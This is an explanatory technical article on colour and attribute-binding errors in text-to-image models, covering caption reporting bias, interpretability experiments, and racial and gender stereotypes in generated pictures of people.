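People rarely mention a colour that readers will take for granted, a habit known as reporting bias. Suppose 95% of the 200,000 banana pictures in the invented collection, or 190,000, show yellow bananas, but only 10,000 of the captions contain "yellow". A blue banana is surprising, so nearly every caption for one would mention its colour. Suppose 200 of the 600 captions with both "banana" and "blue" describe blue bananas, and the rest describe other blue objects, such as plates. Yellow then outnumbers blue by 17 to 1 in the captions but by 950 to 1 in the pictures.

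The share of yellow bananas in the training pictures shapes the model's prior for their colour, while captions with colour words teach the model how those words apply to bananas. The triangle experiment by Park and colleagues showed that leaving colour words out of captions can cause errors as well as distort the counts, even if the pictures stay the same.

A tester should take a random sample of the training pictures of bananas and measure their colours with the same software used on the generated pictures. Web captions may be a poor guide to what newer models were trained on, because many developers replace some of them with longer, machine-written descriptions. These descriptions may state that a banana is yellow when a person wouldn't mention it.

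### The bias amplification paradox

A mismatch between captions and prompts can make a model appear to exaggerate its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation and T is the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

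A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In one illustration, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even 50% split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The researchers tested 62 occupations with four prompts each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. None of the prompts mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. Captions mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected, specifying it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In the engineer example, women appear in 10% of the training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, the same share as in the generated pictures.

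Apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrank as the researchers made the comparison fairer:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All with the occupation in the caption | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words in the caption | 8.66 |
| Those with captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

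Amplification fell to 0.68 points when the training captions themselves were the prompts, so the model mostly reproduced the imbalance in its data. Some of the remaining 4.35 points may be real amplification, since the result differed significantly from zero for two of the four prompts, but it could also come from subtler differences between captions and prompts.

The same mistake is easy to make with bananas. People tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual, so suppose that 10% of banana captions name a colour and that 70% of those pictures show a yellow banana, compared with 98% of the rest. About 95% of all the pictures then show a yellow banana. A model that draws yellow bananas 98% of the time for "a photo of a banana" matches the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, name no colour, although it would seem to exaggerate if compared with the whole dataset.

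The right comparison for a model's pictures of "a blue banana" is with training pictures whose captions contain that phrase. Some of those may show yellow bananas, perhaps because a shop or a band is called Blue Banana. If a third of them do, a model that draws a yellow banana for this prompt a third of the time may be reproducing its data accurately.

### Training models on controlled data

Counts from an existing collection can't rule out every other difference between bananas and mugs. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data they design.

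Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on simple shapes that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training data covered four of the eight combinations, and most of the shapes were red. After four passes through the data, the models drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but their colours leaned heavily towards red until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth pass, they could draw blue shapes that differed from a training combination in one concept. Small blue triangles, which differed in two concepts, took until about the fortieth pass. A consistent error towards the majority colour can therefore be a stage in training. Park and colleagues later showed that a similar model may already have the hidden ability to draw the missing combination.

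The ability to draw small blue triangles seemed to appear suddenly because all three concepts had to be right at once. If a model gets each concept right 80% of the time, independently of the others, its success rate on the combination is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. At 95% per concept, the combination succeeds 86% of the time. Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of how this develops during training. If a model has a chance p of learning each of n concepts at every step, the probability that it has learned all of them after t steps is

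P = [1 − (1 − p)^t]^n

With p = 0.05, a single concept reaches 80% after 32 steps, while a combination of three takes 52.

Multiplying the success rates for each part of a prompt gives a baseline for colour tests. Suppose a model draws a recognisable banana in 80% of pictures, a recognisable mug in 80%, and the requested blue on neutral objects in 80%. It should get all three right in about 51% of pictures, even if it has no association between bananas and yellow. A rate of 20% would need a further explanation. The baseline is approximate because a bad random seed can spoil several parts of a picture at once.

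Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colour, while changing shape required more. Adding the missing examples later was less effective. In another experiment, they switched on one element of the input only for small blue triangles during training, and the model then drew small triangles for two combinations that should have given circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations didn't correct this and sometimes erased concepts the model had already learned. So if fine-tuning on blue bananas fails to correct a colour error, the original data may still have caused it. The researchers caution that such results only suggest hypotheses about large models.

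More recently, in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures of two objects, a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. In one set of experiments, they made the most common sphere colour 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy stayed above 90%, so this mild imbalance did little harm. The experiments don't show what happens with a much larger imbalance, such as the 950 yellow bananas for every blue one in the invented collection above.

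In other experiments, they removed between 10 and 80 of the 100 colour pairs from training. The more pairs they removed, the worse the models did on the missing ones, though more training pictures helped. Uselis and colleagues had found that encoders depend on coverage in a similar way. Replacing the models' simple input encoder with CLIP's text encoder improved the results somewhat but didn't stop the decline, so the encoder alone can't explain the decline.

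These failures differ from the yellow banana and are evidence of a capability limit that comes from the data. Both shapes appeared in all ten colours during training, and only certain combinations, such as a red sphere with a blue cube, were missing. The models mostly substituted similar colours, with purple turning into red or blue, rather than a colour typical of the object. They also ran without guidance, and using it might have made them follow the requested colours more closely.

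Training captions can also limit how well a model binds attributes to objects. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained small CLIP models on pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness and other attributes. To make the data realistic, they examined 100 images from the web collection CC12M. More than 90% had an object that stood out, and such objects are more likely to appear in the caption. When the training data imitated this and other properties of real captions, the models picked the correct caption over one with swapped colours 50.47% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

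Accuracy rose to 94.66% with data designed to teach binding. Every picture in this data had two digits, neither of which stood out, and every caption described both, with 3.5 attributes each on average. Enlarging the model and the training batches raised accuracy on the realistic data only to 54.74%, while training on swapped captions raised it to 77.10%. The digits had no strong typical colours, so a model can fail at binding because of its data without having learned to prefer any particular colour.

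### Tests on open and closed models

A tester can trace colour errors in an open model if its training data are public. Seshadri and colleagues used a search tool called WIMBD to find captions in LAION. A similar search could find pictures of perhaps twenty objects in ten colours, and the tester could then check whether the model fails more often on the rarer object-colour pairs. The analysis should adjust for how often the model fails on each colour with neutral objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 suits this test better than version 1.4 because its text encoder was also trained on LAION data. Version 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, and CLIP's training data are private, so some of the model's associations may come from pictures that nobody outside OpenAI can count.

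A tester can also change the data on a small scale, for example by fine-tuning two copies of an open model on the same few hundred pictures of green mugs, captioned "a mug" for one copy and "a green mug" for the other. If the first copy then draws more green mugs than the second when the prompt asks for a blue one, missing colour words can cause such errors in that model. That wouldn't prove that missing colour words caused the model's yellow bananas. Training a small model from scratch gives more control and takes fairly little compute. Jeong and colleagues trained each of theirs in about five hours on four graphics processors.

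Outsiders can measure a commercial model's default colours and errors but can't count its training pictures. Comparing the errors with LAION counts is a rough substitute, since the company may have filtered its data differently or rewritten the captions. The developer could publish the number of training pictures for each combination of object and colour without releasing the pictures. Only the developer could retrain the model with more pictures of blue bananas or fewer of yellow ones. Retraining at full size would be expensive, but training a smaller model on the same data, with only the banana pictures changed, would be a good test of whether the data caused the error.

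## Looking inside the model

Counts of training pictures may explain why a model tends to draw yellow bananas, but not what went wrong in a particular picture. To find that out, researchers can examine the numbers an open model computes as it turns the prompt into a picture. If the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup" produces a cup of the wrong colour, they can look for the point where the model lost the link between "blue" and the cup.

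### Probes, attention maps and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal vectors. A linear probe takes a vector x and computes Wx + c, where W and c are numbers fitted to examples, and its answer is the option with the highest score. If a probe can predict the cup's colour for prompts it was not trained on, the vector contains that information, though the image model may not use it. A probe also needs a control, because it can score well for the wrong reason. The probes by Koishigarina and colleagues did so on text encoders that ignore which colour goes with which object.

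An attention map shows how heavily each region of the picture draws on each token of the prompt. The weight that region r gives to token i is

a(r, i) = exp(q_r · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_r · k_j / √d)

where the model computes q_r from the region and k_i from the token, and d is the length of these vectors. The region then receives the sum of a(r, i) v_i over all tokens, where v_i is another vector computed from the token. The map displays only the weights. If the vector for "cup" has absorbed some red from earlier in the prompt, it can carry red into the cup's region while the map looks exactly as it should.

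An intervention changes one part of the model and lets the rest run as usual. Researchers can replace a token's vector with one from another prompt (patching), stop one token from influencing another, or strengthen or weaken a feature, which is a pattern of internal activity that tends to occur with one recognisable thing, such as red surfaces. If the colours in the picture change, the altered part can affect colour. This is the only one of the three methods that tests causes directly, but a large enough change can produce effects that never occur in normal use.

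### Where the text encoder mixes the words

In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a red apple and a blue cup", the vector for "apple" can include information from "red" but not "blue", while the vector for "cup" can include information from both. In T5's encoder, each token's vector can also depend on the tokens after it.

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, tested when CLIP does this mixing. They prevented other tokens from drawing on an attribute word, such as a colour, at a single layer of the encoder. Doing this at the first layer raised the rate of missing requested attributes or objects by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point at a middle layer. Blocking words like "a" and "and" at the first layer changed the encoder's output 8.4 times as much but raised the rate by only 1.5 points, so the size of the change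 in output doesn't explain the omissions.

The attention scores in that first layer appear to match colours to objects mostly because the words in a correct pair, such as "blue" and "cup", are close together in the sentence. A correct pair had a higher score than an incorrect one about 97% of the time. When Hong and colleagues controlled for the distance between the words, the figure fell to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

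They also looked for a sign that a word is at risk of having no effect on the picture. For a token vector with coordinates c_1 to c_d, they define token entropy as

H = −(1 / log d) Σ_j p_j log p_j, with p_j = |c_j| / Σ_k |c_k|

The entropy H is 0 if only one coordinate is nonzero and 1 if all are equally large. It was higher for words later in the prompt, even when the same noun appeared in both positions, although the average difference was only 0.0033 in one of the encoders. It was also higher for attributes and objects that the model drew wrongly or left out.

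High entropy tends to occur when a vector points close to the average direction of all CLIP vectors. Rotating vectors towards that direction raised the share of missing attributes and objects from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. The direction therefore affects how often attributes and objects go missing, and entropy is a rough indicator of the direction. On this evidence, the blue cup is at somewhat greater risk than the red apple because it comes second.

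*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) examined which vectors carry the colour into the picture. Stable Diffusion adds an end token to each prompt and pads it to 77 tokens. The researchers encoded prompts with and without a colour word and swapped some of the vectors between the two versions. When the end and padding vectors came from the version without a colour, the model ignored "blue" in "blue apple" and "black" in "black sheep", although the colour word's own vector was still in place. It still followed "red" in "red chair", presumably because red chairs are common.

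*Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and XL make practically no use of padding, which seems to conflict with the result from Zhuang and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Zhuang and colleagues swapped the end token along with the padding, so the end token alone could account for the effect. If it does, a single vector has to represent red, apple, blue and cup together, and the difficulty that Kang and colleagues described for single CLIP vectors applies again.

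T5 mixes less information between words. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used T5 to encode a whole prompt for FLUX, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, replaced the rest with padding and generated a picture from the result. For "a green dog", the picture generated from the vector for "dog" showed no visible green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, content from one appeared in the picture of the other in about 11% of cases. This figure is approximate because the judge model's answers matched people's on only 81% of a small sample.

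The clearest errors involved words with two meanings. The model drew a zebra crossing when given the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts of this kind and replaced the vectors for the affected phrase with vectors made by encoding that phrase on its own. This cut one FLUX model's error rate from 94% to 14%, strong evidence that the encoder caused most of these errors.

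A tester could do the same for colour by taking the vector for "cup" from "a red apple and a blue cup" and generating a picture from it alone. A red cup would mean the encoder had already mixed the words. A cup in some ordinary colour would mean the blue was still in a separate vector and attention had to combine it with the cup.

The encoder may also affect which remedies work. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) added descriptions of the objects' positions to the prompt. This improved colours on Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as on Sana, which uses the language model Gemma as its encoder. Guiding attention directly helped Stable Diffusion more. The paper suggests that CLIP, Stable Diffusion's encoder, represents such instructions poorly, but the two models differ in more than their encoders.

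### How the probe results fit the claim that CLIP cannot bind

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used probes to predict how people had rated 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes, including "Is it yellow?" The predictions were most accurate at the output of CLIP's text encoder and less accurate during denoising, when attributes also became harder to tell apart. The share of attribute pairs that overlapped in the probes but not in people's ratings was 3.7% for CLIP and 20.2% for the output of the denoising network.

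This doesn't contradict the claim that CLIP cannot bind colours to objects, because every prompt was a single noun. A probe that predicts yellow from "banana" alone detects a learned association, which is different from binding.

The decline during denoising could also have another explanation. An object's position in the grid varies with the seed, which makes its attributes harder for a linear probe to detect even if they are all present. The later representations were closer to human judgement on another measure in the same study. The probe results matched people's judgements of whether two attributes were related for 75.8% of pairs in the denoising network's output, compared with 64.8% in CLIP, which separates many attributes that people associate.

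The probes by Koishigarina and colleagues do test binding, since their captions described two objects. To find out whether the binding information was usable, the researchers trained one linear transformation of the text vectors and left both encoders unchanged. On scenes of simple shapes, this raised CLIP's accuracy in choosing between a correct caption and one with swapped colours from 58% to 95%. CLIP's vectors therefore contained the pairings of colours and objects, but its usual way of comparing text with images made almost no use of them.

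An image generator processes CLIP's output through its own layers, which may or may not have learned to extract which colour belongs to which object. To find out, one would have to alter the pairing information in CLIP's output vectors and see whether the colours in the picture swap, because probing the text encoder doesn't test the generator's layers.

### From words to regions

Stable Diffusion 2 and XL use cross-attention, in which the text vectors influence the image but stay the same throughout. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, in which text and image update each other at every step, as *Padding Tone* explains. In these models, the vector for "cup" can contain no information about red when it leaves the encoder and gain some later.

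Joint attention also makes the attention maps harder to interpret. In FLUX, padding tokens start with no information about the prompt but collect some during denoising, and regions with the main objects attend strongly to them. The maps for "blue" and "cup" alone would not show any colour information that passes through the padding tokens.

A colour signal doesn't always specify which object to colour. In *Leveraging Semantic Attribute Binding for Free-Lunch Color Control in Diffusion Models*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) fed exact colours into Stable Diffusion XL through an add-on for reference images. To keep the colour on one object, they had to restrict it to that object's region in the attention map. SynGen's success in the tests by Shomer Chai and colleagues also shows that controlling attention can put colours on the right objects. Faulty attention may not have caused the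 original errors, though, because tighter control could also compensate for word vectors that the encoder had already mixed.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* provides direct evidence that attention and errors do not always coincide. The researchers added noise to existing pictures of two fruits or vegetables, had Stable Diffusion 2 predict that noise under different captions, and mapped where its predictions were wrong. At each noise level, they divided the error on the object named in the caption by the error on the other object, the distractor. A ratio below 1 means that the error was larger on the distractor.

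In the noisiest part of the process, from about step 600 of 1,000 upwards, the ratio fell below 1 for naturally coloured pictures, reaching its lowest point near step 800, and rose above 1 for unnaturally coloured ones. But the attention ratios were nearly identical for both sets. With the caption "a purple carrot and another object", the attention for "carrot" moved to whichever object was purple. Someone looking at an attention map would therefore have inferred the same fault in both sets, even though the errors fell on opposite objects.

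Error on the distractor doesn't prove that the model would paint the attribute there. To check, the researchers ran the full denoising process on a picture of a table and a round clock. With the caption "a square table and another object", square forms appeared on the clock, and they disappeared when the caption left out "square". The attribute visibly moved to the wrong object, but this is one scene and concerns shape. For colour, the study shows only where the errors fall in existing pictures, not in newly generated ones.

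### When the colour is fixed

*DifFRACT* traces what happens inside FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX that needs only four denoising steps. The researchers trained extra networks, called transcoders, to imitate parts of the model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one, such as a feature for red regions of the picture.

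For 20 such target features, text features supplied 89.9% of the total contribution at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth, and the developing picture supplied the rest. An intervention confirmed the shift. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never did. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text influenced the picture for longer.

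*DifFRACT* tested when the prompt affects the image for cats and a watercolour style, but not for colours. If colour follows the same pattern as the cat, the prompt has most of its effect on the cup's colour in the first half of the process. To test this, one could suppress the features for "blue" early in one run and late in another, then compare the cups.

### How red can reach the cup

For "a red apple and a blue cup", *DifFRACT* traced the sources of the picture's "blue" feature. Most were text features for blue, but a few were text features for red, with contributions ten to a hundred times weaker than the main ones. Making these red features 100 times as strong turned the cup red on three of five seeds. On the other two seeds, the red features weren't among the sources, and strengthening them coloured the background instead.

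Leakage can therefore follow an identifiable route through the model, and whether that route exists depends on the seed. The experiment doesn't show that the route causes leaks in normal use, because the cup was blue until the researchers intervened, and multiplying a contribution by 100 can make even the weakest of these sources as strong as the main ones. In the wider test with 16 prompts, raising the multiplier from 30 to 100 reduced the share of blue objects that turned red from 25% to 20%.

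The reverse experiment would be more informative. A tester would collect pictures in which the cup came out red without intervention, weaken the same red features, and generate the pictures again from the same seeds. If the cups turned blue, that would show that those features had caused the leaks.

The tracing is also incomplete. For features of the picture, identified features account for 46% of the traceable total on average, and error terms account for another 30%. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that red reached the cup through attention but not why the cup's region attended to the wrong word.

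### A lost colour word or an overruled one

When a model draws a yellow banana for "a blue banana", the picture alone may not show whether the model lost the word "blue" or whether the learned association between bananas and yellow outweighed it. The model's internal activity should differ between these two cases.

FLUX usually draws "a white stop sign" in red. *DifFRACT* found evidence that the word "white" does affect the picture, but "stop sign" outweighs it. The words "stop sign" activated features that raised the picture's "red" feature, while "white" activated features that lowered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop sign" adds 6 to the red feature and "white" subtracts 4. The total is 2, so the red feature stays active and the sign comes out red. The sign would also be red if the model had lost the word "white", but then nothing would be subtracted.

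The researchers then suppressed features while FLUX drew a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate. Without suppression, 16.7% of the pictures had the requested colour. Suppressing the main red feature corrected only a minority of the pictures. Suppressing three more red features that the objects' names had activated produced the requested colour for 26 to 30 of the 30 seeds for each prompt.

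With five more prompts included, the share of pictures in the requested colour rose from 36.2% to 82.1%. A simpler rule, which picked the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red one, gave 76.7%, not a significant difference. Tracing mainly helped to preserve the objects. The intervention ruined 13.8% of them with tracing and 21.7% with the simpler rule. With tracing, it still ruined the blue strawberry on every seed, perhaps because the model relies on red to draw a recognisable strawberry.

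Suppressing red doesn't add blue, so the pomegranate's blue very probably came from the prompt. The white stop sign is weaker evidence, because white may be the model's next most likely colour for a sign that can't be red. In another experiment, an apple mostly turned green when the researchers suppressed red, although the prompt asked for a red apple. A useful control is therefore to change the colour word in the prompt and keep the suppression the same.

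For a blue banana, the two explanations predict the following:

| Test | "Blue" was lost | "Blue" was overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much "blue" contributes to the banana's region | About as little as with the prompt "a banana" | About as much as for a blue book |
| Suppress the yellow features that "banana" activates | The banana takes another common colour, such as green | The banana turns blue |
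| Keep the suppression and ask for purple | The colour doesn't change | The banana turns purple |
| Put the vectors for "blue" back to full strength | The banana may turn blue | Little changes, as they were already at full strength |

Many real failures will fall between the columns because "blue" will still contribute, but less than it does for the book. Comparing the two contributions gives an estimate of how much of the signal the model lost.

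A colour word can also get lost after the encoder has represented it correctly. *DifFRACT* found a similar failure with the prompt "a room without a cat". The text features for emptiness were active, so a probe would probably have found the right information, but FLUX usually drew the cat anyway. Strengthening those features only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%.

*DifFRACT* comes closest to showing that an object's usual colour can outweigh the colour word in a prompt. It measured the opposing contributions, and its interventions brought out the requested colour. When repeated on FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the intervention corrected 81.9% and 65.7%, respectively, of the pictures that had kept the usual colour. But the paper's comparisons varied the suppressed features and not the colour word, and all its prompts were about objects that are usually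 red.

The best demonstration of a lost colour word comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who removed the colour information themselves by exchanging vectors. Neither study sorted ordinary failures into lost and overruled colour words, so the share of each is unknown even for the models examined.

Running these tests would be slow but feasible on an open model. *DifFRACT* involved inspecting about 2,000 features by hand and tracing about 150 targets, at around 40 minutes per target on a high-end graphics processor. Only the developer could run the tests on a closed commercial model.

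## When the colour belongs to a person

The prompt "a Black doctor and a white child" poses the same binding problem as "a blue banana and a yellow car". But a model that keeps drawing the doctor white and the child Black repeats a stereotype. That makes its error social bias, unlike drawing the banana yellow, whether the cause is a learned association or a binding limit. The tests for objects can help find the cause, although race isn't simply a colour and developers often adjust how their products depict people.

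### The Midjourney exercise of 2023

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist at Oxford, tried to make pictures that reversed the "white saviour" image of global health campaigns. Working with the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens, he typed prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children" into Midjourney 5.1, a commercial image generator. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, an NPR story, reports that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately, but when a prompt asked for both, the children almost always came out Black. By Alenichev's estimate, the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures.

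Specifying that the doctors provided food, vaccines or medicine didn't help. The team also made 152 pictures from prompts about a traditional African healer helping white children. Of these, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child.

Alenichev stressed that he had not designed a rigorous study, but the exercise had some of the right controls. The separate prompts showed that Midjourney could draw each half of the scene, and the rewordings and the number of pictures make chance an unlikely explanation. But a binding limit would produce the same result, because a model that confuses two descriptions can still draw each of them alone. Midjourney may have drawn the children as Black because it applied the word "Black", meant for the doctors, to the children.

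The children changed far more often than the doctors, which counts against a mix-up that affects both equally. But the prompt didn't treat the two groups alike. It named the doctors first, and *TIAM* found that the first object in a prompt is more likely to get its requested colour. It also described the doctors with two words, "Black African", and the children's race with only one. "African" may also have suggested a place where most children are Black.

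The most important missing control was the reversed prompt, "white doctors providing care for Black African suffering children", with the same seeds. As with swapped pairs of objects, comparing the two versions would have helped to separate the explanations:

| If this were the only cause | Original prompt | Reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Association of white doctors with Black patients | Children turn Black and some doctors turn white | Mostly correct |
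| The first description spreads to everyone | Children turn Black | Children turn white |
| "Black African" overpowers "white" | Children turn Black | Doctors turn Black |
| Random mix-ups | Both groups change about equally often | Both groups change about equally often |

Two more prompts would have helped. Moving the scene to a hospital in Norway would have removed the suggestion of Africa, and asking for doctors in green coats with children in yellow shirts would have tested binding without involving race.

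Other results from Midjourney are better evidence of a learned association. The team's prompts about HIV patients produced 148 Black patients and two white ones. If those prompts resembled the published example, "HIV patient receiving care", they named no race, so Midjourney had no racial description to apply to the wrong person. Similarly, when the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant African men on a fashion runway, he got people in tattered clothes. It produced the elegant older Africans he wanted after he supplied about 40 reference pictures, which shows that it could draw them even though its usual response to the words was a stereotype.

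The single correct picture of a healer shows that the model could produce the requested combination, though probably less than 4% of the time. Even in that picture, the child wore several beaded necklaces, which may have leaked from the healer's costume.

The team published the work as a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, the team concluded that racism, sexism and coloniality are social processes embedded in everyday life, including AI. The HIV pictures fit that conclusion well. The pictures of doctors and children show a consistent failure with a stereotyped result, but they don't show what caused it. Outsiders couldn't find the cause by counting training pictures either, because the companies' methods and datasets are notoriously opaque, as Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) point out in *The elephant in the room*.

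### Two people in one picture

In April 2024 journalists reported a similar failure in Meta's image generator. Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to get a picture of an East Asian man with a white woman. As VentureBeat relates, the tool kept drawing two Asian people, and its only accurate mixed couple was an Asian woman with a white husband. CNN's Catherine Thorbecke, in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, tried more combinations:

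| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| An Asian man with a white wife | Two East Asian people |
| An Asian woman with a white husband | Two East Asian people |
| A Black woman with a white husband | Black couples |
| An Asian woman and her Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
| A Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| A Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | As requested |

In these informal tests, swapping the genders didn't help, so the problem was not specific to Asian men. It also occurred with friends, and with "Caucasian" as well as "white". In all five failures, both people had the race of the person named first. That could be leakage, or it could reflect training photographs in which couples and friends usually share a race, so that the first description determines both people.

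Naming the white partner first would show whether the order matters, and asking for two strangers in a queue would show whether the relationship does. After many attempts, Thorbecke got a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman, so the tool could draw some mixed couples. A week after Sato's article, NextShark's *Meta's AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reported that several wordings worked and others still failed, but Meta may have changed the product in the meantime.

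Wan and Chang (2024) studied gender in pairs of people more systematically in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*. They matched 20 occupations stereotyped as male with 20 stereotyped as female, then asked DALL-E 3 to show a person from one occupation on the left and a person from the other on the right. They used both orders and never named a gender. Over 74% of the pictures showed a gender stereotype about occupations.

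Their stereotype score is the percentage of people who match the stereotype minus the percentage who contradict it, so an even split scores 0.

| Occupations | One person per picture | Two people per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as male | −30 | 49.74 |
| Stereotyped as female | 50 | 45 |

A score of −30 means that only 35% of the people in stereotypically male jobs were men. DALL-E 3 therefore drew more women than men for both lists of jobs when drawing one person at a time, but when drawing pairs it made about 75% of the people in stereotypically male jobs men. A test with one person per picture would have missed this. Using both orders rules out a tendency to put men on the left or right. But the prompts didn't specify gender, so the study measures what the model draws by default, not whether it can follow a reversed request, such as one for a female CEO and a male assistant.

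*IMPLICIT-Bench* compares requests for a stereotype with requests for its opposite, although mostly for one person at a time. Each scene has a neutral prompt, one that names the stereotyped attribute and one that names its opposite. In scenes where all three neutral pictures from Qwen-Image showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. In scenes where none of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype, each kind of request succeeded about 38% of the time, and only 2.8% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype.

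The gap therefore grows with the strength of the model's default, as it would if a learned association were overriding the prompt. But, as with the blue banana, a model that dropped the word "woman" from "a woman mover helping with relocation" would also draw a man, its default. The benchmark uses scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so the percentages don't describe ordinary prompts. The pattern was at least as strong in Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used to select the scenes. Its gap rose from 0 to 58.6 percentage points as the default became stronger.

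One can use photographs to test binding between people without relying on stereotypes. *MultiBind* (2026) gives a model reference pictures of several people and a background, then has it reconstruct a real group photograph. Since the correct result is known, a tester can check whether one person's appearance has moved to another.

### Pink hats and other social cues

A colour can affect who appears in a picture even when it describes only their clothes. Li, Chang and Chen, in *How Bias Binds*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, examined prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Their bias adherence score estimates how much the added words, rather than the occupation, connect a prompt to a gender. For each selected word i and gender k, they calculate

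e(i, k) = exp{[cos(c_m, c_i) + cos(p_k, c_i)] / τ}

where c_m is the vector for the occupation, c_i is the vector for the word, and p_k is an average vector for pictures of that gender. The cosines measure similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences count. The share that comes from the added words, and the final score, are

B_k = Σ_(i≠m) e(i, k) / Σ_i e(i, k), and score = max_k |0.5 − B_k|

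In an invented example, the terms for "woman" are 4 for "assistant", 6 for "pink" and 2 for "hat". The added words, "pink" and "hat", contribute 8 of 12, or 0.67, which is 0.17 above an even balance of 0.5. If the terms for "man" are 4, 1 and 3, the added words' share is 0.5 and the deviation is zero. The score is the larger deviation, 0.17.

The score is a poor measure of gender bias on its own. If all three terms were equal for both genders, the share would again be 0.67 and the score 0.17, even though no word would favour women or men. The score is also computed from the prompt's vectors, not from the pictures.

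Li and colleagues therefore also generated 200 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the gender imbalance on a scale where 0 is an even split.

| Occupation | Plain prompt | With clothing or objects added |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average of all occupations tested | 0.69 | 0.69 |

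The additions changed the gender balance for particular jobs but not the average. A colour's effect also depended on the job. Green hats made the imbalance much larger for assistants and some other office workers but smaller for farmers and guards. Blue hats increased the imbalance for physicians, perhaps because surgeons wear blue caps. CLIP, which classified the gender of the people in the pictures, may itself associate pink hats with women.

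Editing the prompt's vectors gives more direct evidence. When the researchers removed the component for "woman" from all the words of "a pink hat", the assistant in their example became male. Removing it from "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. The gender cue was therefore spread across the phrase, as expected from an encoder that mixes information between neighbouring words. Removing the component from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat" produced a hat with nobody wearing it.

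All of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, so the effects of hat colours may not carry over to current models. Newer models also respond to other seemingly neutral words. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for natural prompts that make the people in a picture mostly male or female without mentioning gender. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The search also found gender-skewing prompts for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It targets the worst cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

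Newer models are not necessarily more balanced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of people who appeared white rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The percentage of men also varied more between prompt wordings in the newer model, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, compared with 9.6 in the older one. But with only 20 pictures per occupation for each wording, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation, so this is weak evidence that the newer model is more sensitive to wording.

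Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, changed the setting instead of the clothing. They placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated scenes, as well as using prompts without a scene, and generated 66,240 pictures with four models. For each attribute, such as gender, they measured how far the pictures concentrated on one label:

concentration = 1 − H / log n

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread, and n is the number of possible labels. With two labels, an even split gives 0, a 75–25 split gives 0.19 and a 99–1 split gives 0.92.

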